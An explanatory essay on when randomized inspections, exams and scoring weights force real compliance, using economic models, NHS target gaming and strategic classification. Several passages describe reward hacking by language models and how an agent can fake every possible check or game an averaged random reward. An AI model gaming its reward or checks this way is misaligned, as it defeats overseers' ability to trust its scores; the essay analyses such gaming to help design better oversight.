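# When randomized checking forces real compliance rather than shifting gaming elsewhere

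## What random checks are and why people expect them to stop gaming

A random check is a test, inspection or measurement that people know may come but cannot fully predict. The most familiar example is the unseen exam. Suppose a history course covers twenty topics and the examiner has time to ask about four. If the examiner published the four questions at the start of term, a student could prepare only those, score full marks and learn nothing about the other sixteen topics. If the examiner instead picks the four topics at random and keeps them secret, studying only some of the syllabus is risky, because a student who has learned ten topics has about a 4 per cent chance of having learned all four that come up. The safest plan is to study the whole syllabus, which is what the examiner wanted.

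Many overseers share the examiner's problem. A hospital regulator cannot watch every ward, and a company that trains a language model cannot read every answer. They rely on checks, meaning tests, inspections, metrics or scoring criteria whose results affect how the agent (the student, the hospital, the model) is rewarded or penalized. They hope for real compliance, where the agent does what the overseer wants, rather than gaming, where it only produces the signs of having done so. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, list three forms of gaming: moving effort from valuable work that is hard to measure to work that is easy to measure, exploiting classification rules to make performance look better than it is, and timing decisions to catch a temporarily high reward.

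### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Gaming is possible because overseers usually measure a proxy, something they can count that stands in for what they care about. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, give everyday examples: clicks for what readers like, test scores for how well teachers teach, and arrests for crime. They also describe a study that searched medical records for predictors of stroke and found accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. The records captured strokes only through billing codes for people who had reached a doctor and had the right tests, so the model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care. A proxy can therefore diverge from its goal even when, as in this case, nobody is gaming it.

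A measure diverges from its goal faster once somebody's reward depends on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed this in monetary policy in 1975. Central banks in several countries had looked for a monetary quantity with a stable relationship to inflation and adopted it as a target, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. Goodhart argued more generally that a pattern found in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant have since separated four mechanisms behind it, which Thomas and Uminsky summarise. The proxy may differ from the goal, so that selecting for one doesn't quite select for the other; the two may diverge at extreme values; they may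 be correlated without the proxy causing the goal, so that changing the proxy doesn't affect the goal; or an adversary may game the proxy. Random checks mainly address the fourth mechanism, and it is much less clear that they help with the other three.

The English ambulance service is a well-documented case of gaming. From 2001 the Department of Health gave every National Health Service (NHS) organisation in England an annual star rating based on about 50 targets, and managers who did badly risked being sacked. One target required ambulances to reach 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. It had existed since 1996 without much effect, and in 1999–2000 some ambulance trusts managed only 40 per cent. After it became a key target for the 2002–03 ratings, even the worst trust reached nearly 70 per cent. But *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006)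 reports that the Commission for Health Improvement, then the NHS inspectorate, found evidence that a third of trusts had "corrected" their response times to bring them under eight minutes. The corrected records had a spike at eight minutes instead of the uneven decline expected in accurate ones. The definition of a life-threatening call was also open to interpretation, and trusts put anything from under 10 to over 50 per cent of their emergency calls in that category. There were also strong allegations that some trusts had moved depots from the countryside into towns, which would actually get ambulances to more calls within eight minutes, but at the expense of rural callers.

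Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody had audited the figures systematically, but some of it probably was. In March 2003 England reported almost no patients waiting more than twelve months for a planned admission, against 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. These are also reported figures, but the gap is large, which helps explain why critics of gaming might still prefer repairing a target system to scrapping it.

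Machine learning has the same structure in a purer form, since training a model consists largely of raising a score. Researchers call it reward hacking when a trained system scores well on its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the proxy reward for a legal reasoning model favoured surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from -0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed flat. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the usual pattern. Early in training, high proxy scores go with real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's own training, where superficial features dominate the score.

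Gaming does not require an intention to cheat. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) sums up the literature as finding that the gap between proxy and goal widens with optimization pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, within its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes its expected proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. A much cruder proxy can still do some good if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. This result bears on random checks because an agent that maximizes its average score over a random draw of criteria still faces one fixed proxy, the average of the criteria.

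### From Bentham to the English hospitals

Unpredictable testing is an old answer to these problems. In the *Constitutional Code* of 1830, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted candidates for the civil service not to know which part of their field the examination would cover. In a passage that Ederer and colleagues quote, he argued that this would give them the greatest possible inducement to study by "making aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". But if past papers show that the examiners favour certain topics, aptitude in those topics becomes more necessary than in the rest.

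In *Control Over Bureaucracy*, an article first published in 1995, Hood (2009) named the general idea "contrived randomness" and listed it as one of four basic ways to control public officials, along with competition, mutuality and review. One example is reassigning tax officials to new posts at random.

Hood and Gwyn Bevan, a professor of management science, then applied the idea to the star ratings. In the first two years of the ratings, until about a week before publication, hospital managers knew only that the scores would reflect the government's stated priorities. For the third year, the Commission for Health Improvement published the list of targets while the year was still running, and there was pressure to publish the full formula before each year began. In *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, Bevan and Hood (2004) compared this to demanding that every speed camera carry a notice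 of when it is on and what speed sets it off. They argued for "more randomness in the assessment of performance, at the expense of transparency", mainly by analogy with the unseen examination. Bevan had until recently directed the Commission's office for information on healthcare performance, so he knew the ratings from the inside. They had evidence of gaming under predictable targets to support their proposal, but no trial of random assessment.

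Bevan and Hood did not want to randomize everything. An announced inspection can prompt an organisation to examine itself carefully, and making every visit a surprise would remove that prompt. They also thought that managers who cannot tell what will count in an assessment may become fatalistic and treat it as a lottery, when good management needs strategy and direction.

### Four things an overseer can randomize

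The 2004 proposal classed unannounced visits, unknown assessors, uncertain targets and unpredictable weights all as randomness. These devices, which people often conflate, are better treated separately because an overseer can randomize any one of them and leave the rest entirely predictable, and because they fail in different ways.

Take timing. Inspectors of English care homes had a legal duty to make unannounced visits when Bevan and Hood wrote. A surprise visit works against the burst of effort that comes before a known date and fades after it. It does nothing about content. A home that knows inspectors will look at its medicine records can keep the records in perfect order all year and neglect whatever inspectors never look at. Surprise also has little force where faking is quick, since the agent can then put up the façade when the inspector knocks. (A visit does have an advantage over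 statistics that has nothing to do with timing. Bevan and Hood cite an observation from nursing homes in the United States and Australia that inspections rarely pass without a member of staff giving the inspectors a useful tip-off.)

An overseer can instead publish the test and randomize who has to take it, as a tax authority does when it audits a random sample of returns. The agent then doesn't know whether it will be checked at all. This fails when the chance of selection is so small, or the penalty so light, that the agent can ignore it. Coverage in the NHS was thin. In 2002 the Audit Commission spot-checked waiting-time data at 41 trusts, in a rating system that came to cover about 600 organisations, and found reporting errors at 19 of the 41 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Choosing the assessor at random, a related method that Bevan and Hood also mention, makes it harder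 for the agent to prepare for one inspector's habits.

An examination randomizes criteria. Everybody sits it on a known date, but the questions vary. *What Might Be Required for Inspections to Be Considered Fair?*, a commentary on health facility inspections in Kenya, explains that inspectors who always use the same indicators invite organisations to falsify those numbers, or to improve them briefly before the visit without any lasting change in care. However, the overseer draws the criteria from a list, and gaming or neglect can move to anything important that the list omits. A single easy trick could also satisfy everything on the list.

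Lastly, the overseer can measure the same things every time and randomize how much each one counts. In a well-known but probably apocryphal story, a Soviet nail factory made only enormous nails because its target was in tonnes. Bevan and Hood suggest leaving the manager unsure whether tonnage or the number of nails will decide the assessment. Fixed public weights have caused trouble at real institutions too. *U.S. News* ranked American law schools by a known formula, with 40 per cent for perceived quality, 25 for selectivity, 20 for placing graduates in jobs and 15 for faculty resources. Ederer and colleagues describe schools that cut their full-time intake to raise admitted students' median test score, or created make-work jobs for their own graduates.

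Random weights push an agent to spread its effort only if it minds the risk of working on measures that then get little weight. Surprise visits don't depend on the agent's attitude to risk in this way. Random weights are also the only one of the four devices that saves the overseer no work. An examiner who draws four topics marks only four answers, but a regulator who draws weights still has to measure everything that might receive one. And no choice of weights would reward the nail factory for quality, since neither tonnage nor the number of nails measures whether the nails are any good.

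### Randomness and secrecy

Random checks and secret checks are different policies, although both leave the agent uncertain and the term "opacity" covers both. With a random check, the agent knows which checks are possible but not which one will be drawn, while with a secret check it doesn't know which are possible.

Bevan and Hood point out that a lottery's organisers can reveal all its rules without enabling anyone to predict the numbers. They wanted performance targets to be transparent in process and in retrospect, but not in real time, so that a hospital would know how the overseer chooses and could verify the choice afterwards. *What Might Be Required for Inspections to Be Considered Fair?* holds that organisations should know beforehand the criteria inspectors might use, but that inspectors should be free to choose a theme from among them. Publishing the list of criteria and drawing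 from it at random satisfies both conditions, whereas keeping the criteria secret does not.

The two policies also fail in different ways. A secret can leak, or agents can work it out from past results, and the overseer then has a predictable target again. A random draw can't leak before it takes place, but agents can study its list for as long as they like, and an agent with enough time or skill can look for a way to satisfy everything on it. Secrecy at least makes that search harder.

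Several of the usual examples of random checks involve secrecy instead. When *U.S. News* signalled in 2010 that it would stop being "totally transparent" about its method, it proposed withholding details and did not mention random selection. The first two years of star ratings, which Bevan and Hood liken to an unseen examination, seem similar, because managers knew the government's priorities but had to guess the formula. Ederer and colleagues do model a random choice. The employer commits in advance to choosing, with equal probability, between two payment formulas that the worker already knows. Evidence that hiding a formula reduces gaming would therefore not show that a random draw from a published list also does, or the reverse.

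### What unpredictability might do instead

The examination example may make random checking look more effective than it is. Random questions work there because learning history is about the easiest way to prepare for any question on it, and because the syllabus roughly matches what the examiner wants students to know. The first condition can fail when marking rewards something other than knowledge. By 2020 at least 22 American states used essay-grading software that relied mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling, and Thomas and Uminsky report that computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words scored well. Keeping the essay question secret until the day would do little to stop a student who knew this, because they could use the same padding for many questions. The second condition can fail when the syllabus leaves out something students should know,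 because the exam then gives them no reason to study it, however random the questions on everything else.

An agent that cannot predict its checks can respond in at least three ways. It can comply, fake more things than before, or shift its gaming and neglect to places that won't be checked. Its choice depends first on whether faking everything that might be checked takes more effort than doing the real work.

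## The cost comparison that decides whether random checks work

Suppose an overseer will draw one check from a list S, and the agent knows the list but not which check will be drawn. S is the support of the draw, meaning the set of all checks that have some chance of being drawn. Real compliance costs the agent C and passes any check in S. The agent can instead choose a set T of checks from S and prepare a fake for each, at a minimum cost of F(T), measured in the same units as C. If the overseer draws a check in T, the fake passes. Otherwise, the agent fails and loses L, which might be a fine, a job or a reward.

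Write p(T) for the probability that the draw falls in T. Faking T costs F(T) in preparation, plus the penalty L with probability 1 − p(T). An agent that wants the lowest average cost therefore complies only if

C ≤ F(T) + L(1 − p(T)) for every set T of checks in S.

The agent will fake if even one set T breaks the inequality, so the two extreme cases each give a condition that must hold. If T is empty, the agent prepares nothing and is certain to fail. The inequality becomes C ≤ L, which means the penalty must be at least as large as the cost of the real work. If T is the whole list, the agent is certain to pass, and the inequality becomes C ≤ F(S). Neither the penalty nor the odds appear in this condition, because an agent that can pass every check never pays the penalty, whichever check is drawn. If faking the whole list costs less than doing the real work, changing the penalty or the odds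 won't make the agent comply.

The same reasoning shows that drawing one check at random never deters more than running all of them. If the overseer ran the whole list and imposed L for any failure, faking only part of it would be pointless because the agent would still fail. The overseer would need only C ≤ L and C ≤ F(S). A random draw needs both of those and also every condition in between, where the agent fakes only part of the list. The advantage of a random draw is that it takes less work, roughly a tenth as much if the overseer runs one check out of ten.

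### A worked example

Suppose there are ten equally likely checks, complying costs C = 20, the penalty for failing is L = 25, and the agent must fake each check separately at a cost of 3. Doing nothing costs 25, and faking all ten checks costs 30. Faking only some of them costs between 25 and 30, because each fake costs 3 and removes a one-in-ten chance of losing 25, which is worth only 2.5. The agent therefore complies, because complying costs only 20.

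If the overseer had announced the check in advance, the agent could have faked that one check at a cost of 3. The random draw raises the cost of faking safely from 3 to 30. This is the whole benefit of randomness in the example, since no individual check becomes harder to fool.

If the agent gets better at faking and each fake costs 1.5, faking all ten costs 15, which is less than the 20 it costs to comply. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would only make the agent more careful to fake all ten. The agent breaks even when each fake costs 2, so a fairly modest improvement in skill is enough to move it from full compliance to full faking.

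Fakes can also share costs. Suppose the agent finds one trick that costs 5 to develop and 1 to adapt to each check, as a student might find a style of padding that fools essay-grading software and adapt it to each question. Faking all ten checks again costs 15, so the agent does better by faking than by complying at 20, even if L = 100. The overseer can respond by adding six more checks of the same kind. The trick then costs 5 + 16 = 21, which makes complying slightly better. (Leaving one check unfaked wouldn't help the agent, since it would save 1 but add a one-in-sixteen chance of losing 100.) The longer list costs a complying agent nothing extra because the real work passes the new checks too.

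But if the trick passes the new checks unchanged, faking the whole list still costs 15, no matter how many checks the overseer adds. The length of a list is therefore a poor guide to how well it deters faking. Deterrence depends on how much each new check adds to the cost of the cheapest way to fake the whole list. Whether agents find tricks that cover every check is an empirical question.

The example also helps resolve an apparent conflict in the literature on strategic classification, the study of how people change their behaviour or their data in response to an automated decision rule. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) consider an overseer who publishes a set of classifiers with their probabilities and draws one for each decision. They prove that the best random mixture is never worse than the best single classifier. On three datasets, an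 even mixture of two decision trees did better than the best single classifier when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard. This is consistent with the result that a draw never deters more than the full list, so an overseer who can run every check has no need to draw. Geary and Gouk compare the draw with one fixed rule, which is like comparing a draw from ten possible checks with one announced check.

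### Partial faking and the odds of the draw

The conditions between the two extremes matter when some checks are much easier to fake than others. Suppose C is still 20 and L is still 25, but nine of the ten checks cost 1 each to fake and the tenth costs 30. Faking the whole list then costs 39, so both extreme conditions hold, and an overseer who ran all ten checks would get compliance. But if the overseer runs only one check, chosen uniformly at random, the agent can fake the nine easy ones for 9 and accept a one-in-ten chance of losing 25, for an average total of 11.5, well below 20.

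The overseer could fix this by raising the penalty to 110, or by drawing five of the ten checks each time instead of one. It could also keep a single draw and a penalty of 25, but draw the hard check at least 44 per cent of the time.

Changing the odds is the cheapest of these remedies. When the agent has to fake each check separately, the rule is to draw each check with a probability proportional to what it costs to fake. Faking checks that make up a third of the total faking cost then removes exactly a third of the risk. The agent's total cost is always a weighted average of F(S), the cost of faking everything, and L, the cost of doing nothing, so faking only some of the checks can't cost less than both. With these odds, a single draw deters as much as running the whole list. In the example, the hard check would come up about 77 per cent of the time. But the overseer has to know what each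 check costs to fake, and those costs change as agents learn.

No choice of odds works if faking records together is harder than faking them separately. Suppose an agent can falsify either of two records for 1, but making two false records agree with each other costs 4. Let L = 4 and C = 3.5. An overseer who inspects both records gets compliance, because complying costs 3.5 and the agent's alternatives each cost 4. If the overseer inspects only one record at random, the agent can falsify whichever is more likely to be inspected, at an expected cost of at most 1 + 4/2 = 3, which is less than C. The agent doesn't need to make two false records agree, because the overseer never compares them.

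### What penalties can do

Economists usually analyse deterrence in terms of the probability and severity of punishment. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. For people who neither like nor dislike risk, the deterrent is the probability of conviction multiplied by the punishment. Catching and convicting offenders requires spending on police, judges and juries, but a government can convict fewer of them and keep the same deterrent by raising the punishment in proportion. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy for such people is to push the probability of conviction close to zero and make the punishment correspondingly severe. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals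 but punished those they convicted so harshly.

The last term of the inequality, L(1 − p(T)), is Becker's product of the penalty and the chance of detection. In the original example, where each fake costs 3, an overseer could check only one agent in five, raise L from 25 to 125, and still satisfy every condition at a fifth of the checking cost. This trade works as long as the agent runs some risk of detection. An agent that has faked the whole list runs no risk, so its expected penalty is zero however large the fine.

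Some recent models keep the whole problem within Becker's framework by assuming that every false claim carries a risk of detection. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, inflate their reported income for 0.3 or inflate their reported assets for 0.2. Approval is worth 1 to the applicant and getting caught is worth −1, so detection costs them 2. If the lender detects 5 per cent of fakes, inflating assets costs 0.2 plus an expected loss of 0.1, so the applicant lies. If it detects 40 per cent, inflating assets costs 1.0 and inflating income costs 1.1, so the applicant earns the credential. The paper shows that, in general, a lie stops being worthwhile exactly when the probability of detection times the loss from being caught reaches the amount the lie saves over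 the honest alternative. Inflating assets saves 0.4, so a detection rate of 20 per cent would have been enough.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a similar problem for benefits and loans, where agents may falsely claim to belong to a better-paid category. In one of their examples, the lower category pays 1, the higher pays 2, and the penalty for a false claim to the higher is 4. Lying stops being profitable once the auditor checks a quarter of the higher claims, or an eighth if the penalty is 8. They prove that a larger penalty can never leave the auditor worse off, because the auditor can always reduce the number of audits in proportion. Their model assumes that an audit always exposes a false report, which amounts to making F(S) infinite. They leave noisy and partial verification as an open problem.

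*Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik 1990) showed that when offenders can spend resources on avoiding detection, the best fine is not necessarily the largest possible one, because a higher fine gives them more reason to hide. The ten checks that cost 1.5 each to fake are an extreme example. If the fine L is 10, the agent does nothing, fails openly and pays it. If the overseer raises L to 100, the agent spends 15 on faking all ten checks. The higher fine produces no compliance, and the overseer can no longer see the failure.

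Dechenaux and Samuel (2016), in *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, model a firm that can invest in avoiding detection and a regulator that chooses how often to inspect and how large a fine to set. They found that the best fine is always the maximum when inspections are a surprise, but may be lower when they are announced. This gives some support for combining surprise inspections with high fines, at least where surprise makes violations harder to hide.

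### When announcing the check works better

If the penalty is too small for C ≤ L to hold, keeping the draw secret can be worse than announcing it. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses speeding as an example. If a few police officers could be anywhere on a long road, the chance of a fine at any given spot may be too small to deter anyone, so people speed everywhere. If the police announce where they will be, drivers at least slow down there.

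The same thing can happen in an exam. Suppose a course has ten topics, each takes 2 units of effort to learn, and the examiner will ask about one. Unlike the agent in the basic inequality, the student can do part of the work. If the topic is secret and the penalty for failing is equivalent to 15 units of effort, learning a topic avoids a one-in-ten chance of that penalty. This is worth only 1.5 units, so the student learns nothing. If the examiner announces the topic, the student learns it, because 2 units of effort avoid a certain penalty of 15. With a penalty of 25, learning each topic is worth 2.5 units under a secret draw, so the student learns all ten, while an announcement would cut this to one. Under a secret draw, the student switches from learning nothing to learning everything at a penalty of 20, which equals the effort needed to learn the whole course.

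Lazear concludes that the best rule depends on the costs of learning and of monitoring. Examiners should tell students who find learning difficult exactly what the test requires, because a weak incentive spread over the whole syllabus is too weak to make them learn any of it. Students who learn easily do better with a less specific test. By the same reasoning, Bevan and Hood's proposal to make targets for English hospitals unpredictable would help only if the sanctions were heavy enough to make work on all the targets worthwhile. Announcing the topic also has a weakness, because the student then has to fake only that topic. If cheating on it had a cost of 1, the announcement would produce no learning either.

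### Effort that no scoring rule can induce

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, derive a condition similar to C ≤ F(S) without any random draw. In their model, an evaluator combines several measured features, such as a test score and a homework score, into an overall score. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among activities, only some of which the evaluator wants, and each activity raises certain features. They ask when there is a scoring rule that can lead the agent to choose the wanted activities, provided that better features never lower the score.

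Whether any scoring rule can work depends on a quantity called substitutability, written κ. It is the smallest total amount of effort, of any kind, that raises every feature at least as much as one unit of the wanted effort does. One unit of the wanted effort itself meets this condition, so κ is never more than 1. If κ is less than 1, no scoring rule works, because the agent can replace the wanted effort with a smaller mixture, keep every feature at least as high, and use the leftover effort to raise its score further. If κ equals 1, some scoring rule works, and a weighted sum of the features is enough.

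In their classroom example, a unit of studying adds 2 to the student's performance on both the test and the homework. A unit of cheating adds 3 to the test alone, and a unit of copying adds 3 to the homework alone, so either raises its own mark more than studying does. But matching one unit of studying on both marks takes 2/3 of a unit of cheating and 2/3 of a unit of copying, or 4/3 in total, so the teacher can induce studying. If marks rise in proportion to effort, any weight on the test between 1/3 and 2/3 induces studying. Outside that range, the student does better by cheating on the test or copying the homework, whichever counts more. If cheating and copying each added 5 instead of 3, matching a unit of studying would take only 4/5 of a unit in total, and no weights would induce studying.

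Here the unit of studying plays the role of C, and the 4/3 or 4/5 plays the role of F(S). In both models, real work can be the better choice even when faking any single check would take less effort, because real work counts towards every check at once and each fake counts towards only one. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a restaurant on a review site, which can buy good reviews or pay people to check in, but can raise both its rating and its visitor numbers by serving better food. The condition C ≤ F(S) doesn't include the penalty or the odds, and κ similarly doesn't depend on the weights or the agent's budget. Randomizing the weights can't help when κ is below 1, because the mixture that takes less effort does at least as well on every feature, and therefore under every weighting the overseer might draw.

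Another of their constructions resembles the shared trick. Two worthwhile activities each add 3 per unit of effort to a feature of their own, and one unwanted activity adds 2 per unit to both features. The evaluator can induce either worthwhile activity alone by rewarding only its feature, but it cannot induce both together, because half a unit of each adds 1.5 to both features and three quarters of a unit of the unwanted activity does the same. A shortcut that is an inefficient way to raise any single feature can still take the least effort when several must be raised together.

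### What the comparison assumes

The inequality assumes that an agent who complies always passes. Suppose instead that honest work fails the drawn check 5 per cent of the time by mistake, while a good fake always passes. Complying then costs C + 0.05L, which is 21.25 in the original example, still less than doing nothing at 25 or faking everything at 30. But a heavier penalty now makes complying more costly too. At L = 200 complying costs 30, the same as faking the whole list, and above that faking is the better choice. (If fakes trigger false alarms at the same rate as honest work, the two effects cancel.) Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that when audits sometimes accuse honest people, welfare is highest at the level of auditing that just deters gaming, and falls beyond it. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties with little detection, while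 a planner who counts that harm will prefer lighter penalties with more detection.

The checks also need to measure what they claim to and, together, cover the whole job. F(S) is the lowest cost of passing every check without real compliance, and one way to pass is to do only the work the checks cover. If a course has twenty topics that cost 1 each to learn and the examiner draws from only sixteen of them, a student can pass for certain at a cost of 16. C is 20, so C ≤ F(S) fails even though the student hasn't cheated.

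The overseer must also carry out the draw as promised. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) proves that in many natural cases with a single measured feature, any randomized classifier that is more accurate than the best fixed one is unstable from the classifier's standpoint. Audits have a similar problem. Once everybody complies, each check looks like a waste of money, but an overseer who skips the checks for that reason removes the reason to comply.

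Finally, the inequality assumes that the agent knows a fixed list and cares only about its average cost. An agent that is unsure what is on the list will act on its beliefs about S, which may be wrong in either direction. An agent that dislikes risk will accept a sure loss of more than 2.5 to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing 25, so it finds partial faking less attractive. Its attitude to risk doesn't affect C ≤ F(S), however, because the costs of complying and of faking the whole list are both certain.

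## Random scoring weights and the agent's attitude to risk

Whether random weights prevent lopsided effort, such as a hospital working only on the targets it finds easy, can depend on the agent's dislike of risk. That dislike can't make a list of checks effective if faking the whole list takes little effort. Ederer and colleagues study lopsided effort in a model with one employer, one worker and two tasks, where real compliance means doing a reasonable amount of both.

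### Why announced contracts fail

The employer can't see the worker's effort, only a noisy measure of performance on each task. Half of workers find task 1 easier and half find task 2 easier, and only the worker knows which. If the worker puts effort a into the easier task and b into the harder one, the total cost of effort is ½(a + λb)². At λ = 1.2, a unit of effort on the harder task counts as much as 1.2 units on the easier one.

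Suppose the employer announces a linear contract, which pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each task. If the two rates are equal, every worker does only the cheaper task. To get someone to do both, the contract must pay exactly λ times as much for the dearer task. (Even then, the worker is indifferent about how to divide the effort, and the model assumes that they choose the split the employer prefers.)

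The employer doesn't know which task a worker finds easier, but could offer a choice of two contracts. Contract A pays 1 for task 1 and 1.2 for task 2, and contract B does the reverse. The employer hopes that workers who find task 1 easier will choose A. After effort costs, these workers would gain 0.5 by dividing their effort under A, but 0.72 by working only on task 1 under B, which pays more for it. The employer could add 0.22 to the fixed sum in A to make up the difference. But then workers who find task 2 easier would choose A and do only task 2, because this would gain them 0.94, compared with 0.5 from dividing their effort under B.

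Ederer and colleagues prove that linear contracts cannot solve this problem. No menu of sums and rates gets both kinds of worker to do both tasks, however slightly the tasks differ in difficulty. The extra pay that persuades one kind of worker to do the task they find harder is even more attractive to the other kind, who find that task easier.

### How a coin flip balances effort

Now suppose the employer commits to flipping a fair coin, and the worker learns the result only after doing the work. The coin decides which task earns the rate β and which earns kβ, where k is less than 1 and can be negative. If k = 0, only one task earns anything, so a worker who has done only the easier task has an even chance of earning nothing for it. Doing some of the harder task as well is a form of insurance against that.

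How much insurance the worker buys depends on their risk aversion, r, which is zero for somebody who cares only about average pay. When the worker does both tasks, two equations determine their effort:

a + λb = β(1 + k)/(λ + 1)

exp[rβ(1 − k)(a − b)] = (λ − k)/(1 − kλ)

The first equation gives total effort weighted by its cost, which doesn't depend on r. The second gives the gap between the tasks, and with β = 1 and k = 0 it becomes exp[r(a − b)] = λ. Effort on a task is rewarded only if the coin favours that task. The worker has done more of the cheaper task, so they are poorer when the coin favours the costlier one, and extra money is then worth more to them by a factor of exp[r(a − b)]. They move effort to the costlier task until this factor has fallen to λ, where the greater value of the money offsets the greater cost of earning it.

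At λ = 1.2, the gap between the two efforts is ln(1.2)/r, or about 0.182/r. A worker with r = 2 puts about 0.256 into the easier task and 0.165 into the harder one. At r = 4, the efforts are closer, at about 0.231 and 0.186. A worker with r below about 0.40 puts no effort into the harder task. The employer can lower this threshold by raising the stakes, and doubling β to 2 lowers it to about 0.10. But no increase in the stakes can make a worker with r = 0 balance effort across the two tasks.

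The weights also have to differ enough. If k is 1/λ or more, which is about 0.83 here, the easier task pays at least as well for the effort however the coin lands, so the worker does only that task. Reducing k towards −1 makes the worker's efforts on the two tasks more equal, but it also reduces total effort unless the employer raises β to compensate.

### When the added risk is worth its cost

Workers who dislike risk want higher pay for bearing it, so the employer must pay them more under the coin flip. Ederer and colleagues prove that the coin flip can beat the best announced contract only if three conditions hold. First, the employer must not know which task the worker finds easier, since otherwise it could pay λ times as much for the other one. Second, the worker must be risk-averse enough to do both tasks under the coin flip, or the added risk achieves nothing. Third, the employer must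 value balance enough to justify the extra effort it takes. In the model, this means that δ exceeds λ, where the employer's benefit is (δ × the smaller effort + the larger effort)/(δ + 1).

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because the coin flip adds risk in two ways. The first is the lottery itself, but in the example, at r = 2, the employer has to pay only about 0.002 extra to compensate the worker for it. A more risk-averse worker needs less compensation for the lottery, because they divide their work more evenly and their pay depends less on the coin. The second is measurement noise, which costs more. A contract that pays for both tasks averages out some of the errors, but the coin flip makes pay depend on one measure alone. If the errors are independent and each has a variance of 0.02, the employer pays 0.020 to compensate the worker for noise, compared with about 0.008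 under an announced contract with equal rates and the same total effort.

Even so, the coin flip can be much better for the employer. With δ = 3 and the other numbers unchanged, the paper's formulas give the employer a net payoff of about 0.063 from the coin flip and at most 0.049 from the best announced menu. That menu gets one kind of worker to do both tasks but doesn't get balanced effort from the other kind. The coin flip does best when the worker has only a weak preference between the tasks or is very risk-averse, or when the measures are precise or their errors move together.

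This result holds only if effort changes how much the worker stands to gain or lose from the coin flip. Ederer and colleagues point out that in an earlier model by MacDonald and Marx, where each task either succeeds or fails and effort only changes the odds, a coin flip would not make effort more balanced across tasks, even if the worker disliked risk. Many checks are pass-or-fail in this way.

The comparison is also only with linear contracts. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that some non-linear announced contract could always give the worker the same incentives as the coin flip at a lower cost to the employer. They prefer the coin flip because such a contract would be hard to describe and understand, and they cite experiments in which people with complicated pay schemes chose efforts further from the best ones. So even with risk-averse workers, the case for the coin flip is that it is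 simpler than the fixed rule it would replace.

### A random score has a fixed average

A worker with r = 0 cares only about average pay. With β = 1 and k = 0, each task pays at a rate of 1 with probability 0.5, so this worker treats the coin flip like an announced contract that pays at a rate of 0.5 for both tasks. They put 0.5 units of effort into the easier task and none into the harder one. Changing k changes the average rate equally for both tasks, so the worker still does only the easier one.

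The same argument applies to any random scoring rule. Suppose the overseer draws rule i with probability pᵢ, and that rule i gives an action x the score Rᵢ(x). The expected score of x is then

R̄(x) = p₁R₁(x) + p₂R₂(x) + …

If the odds are fixed and the agent must act before it learns which rule applies, R̄ gives each action's expected score. An agent that maximizes its expected score will therefore act exactly as it would if the overseer had announced R̄ and used it every time.

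*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves a version of this for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to choose actions that earn reward over time. When the reward function is uncertain, the behaviour that maximizes expected total reward is also the best behaviour under the average reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats this as a problem for robots that are unsure what their designers want, because a robot that plans for the average ignores its own uncertainty. The paper instead has the robot plan for the worst case among several possible reward functions, which makes it risk-averse.

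The standard objective in reinforcement learning is risk-neutral, but developers can change it. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) describes an alternative that applies an exponential function to future rewards before averaging them. The sign of one parameter determines whether the agent avoids or seeks risk, and as the parameter approaches zero, the objective becomes the ordinary average. So if random criteria improve a model trained on the ordinary objective, risk aversion isn't the reason.

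An overseer might try to get the same caution from a risk-neutral agent by punishing failure heavily. Suppose a grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 on one of ten criteria, drawn at random. The agent can give a lopsided answer, which would score 1 on nine criteria and 0 on the tenth, or an even answer, which would score 0.8 on all ten. It gives the lopsided answer because the expected score is higher, at 0.9. If the overseer subtracts 20 whenever the score is below 0.5, the lopsided answer's expected score falls to 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and the agent switches to the even one.

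The penalty has improved the agent's behaviour, but the agent is still maximizing a fixed target, an average that it could work out in advance. A trick that scored 0.95 on every criterion without any real work would beat both answers under either rule.

The employer can also balance effort across tasks by making the reward rise more slowly as performance improves. Suppose the worker's pay in the two-task model is the square root of performance on the task the coin selects, ignoring noise. At λ = 1.2, a risk-neutral worker (r = 0) would then do about 0.69 units of the harder task for every unit of the easier one. An employer who measured both tasks and paid half of each square root would get the same result without a coin, so the coin only saves the employer one measurement here.

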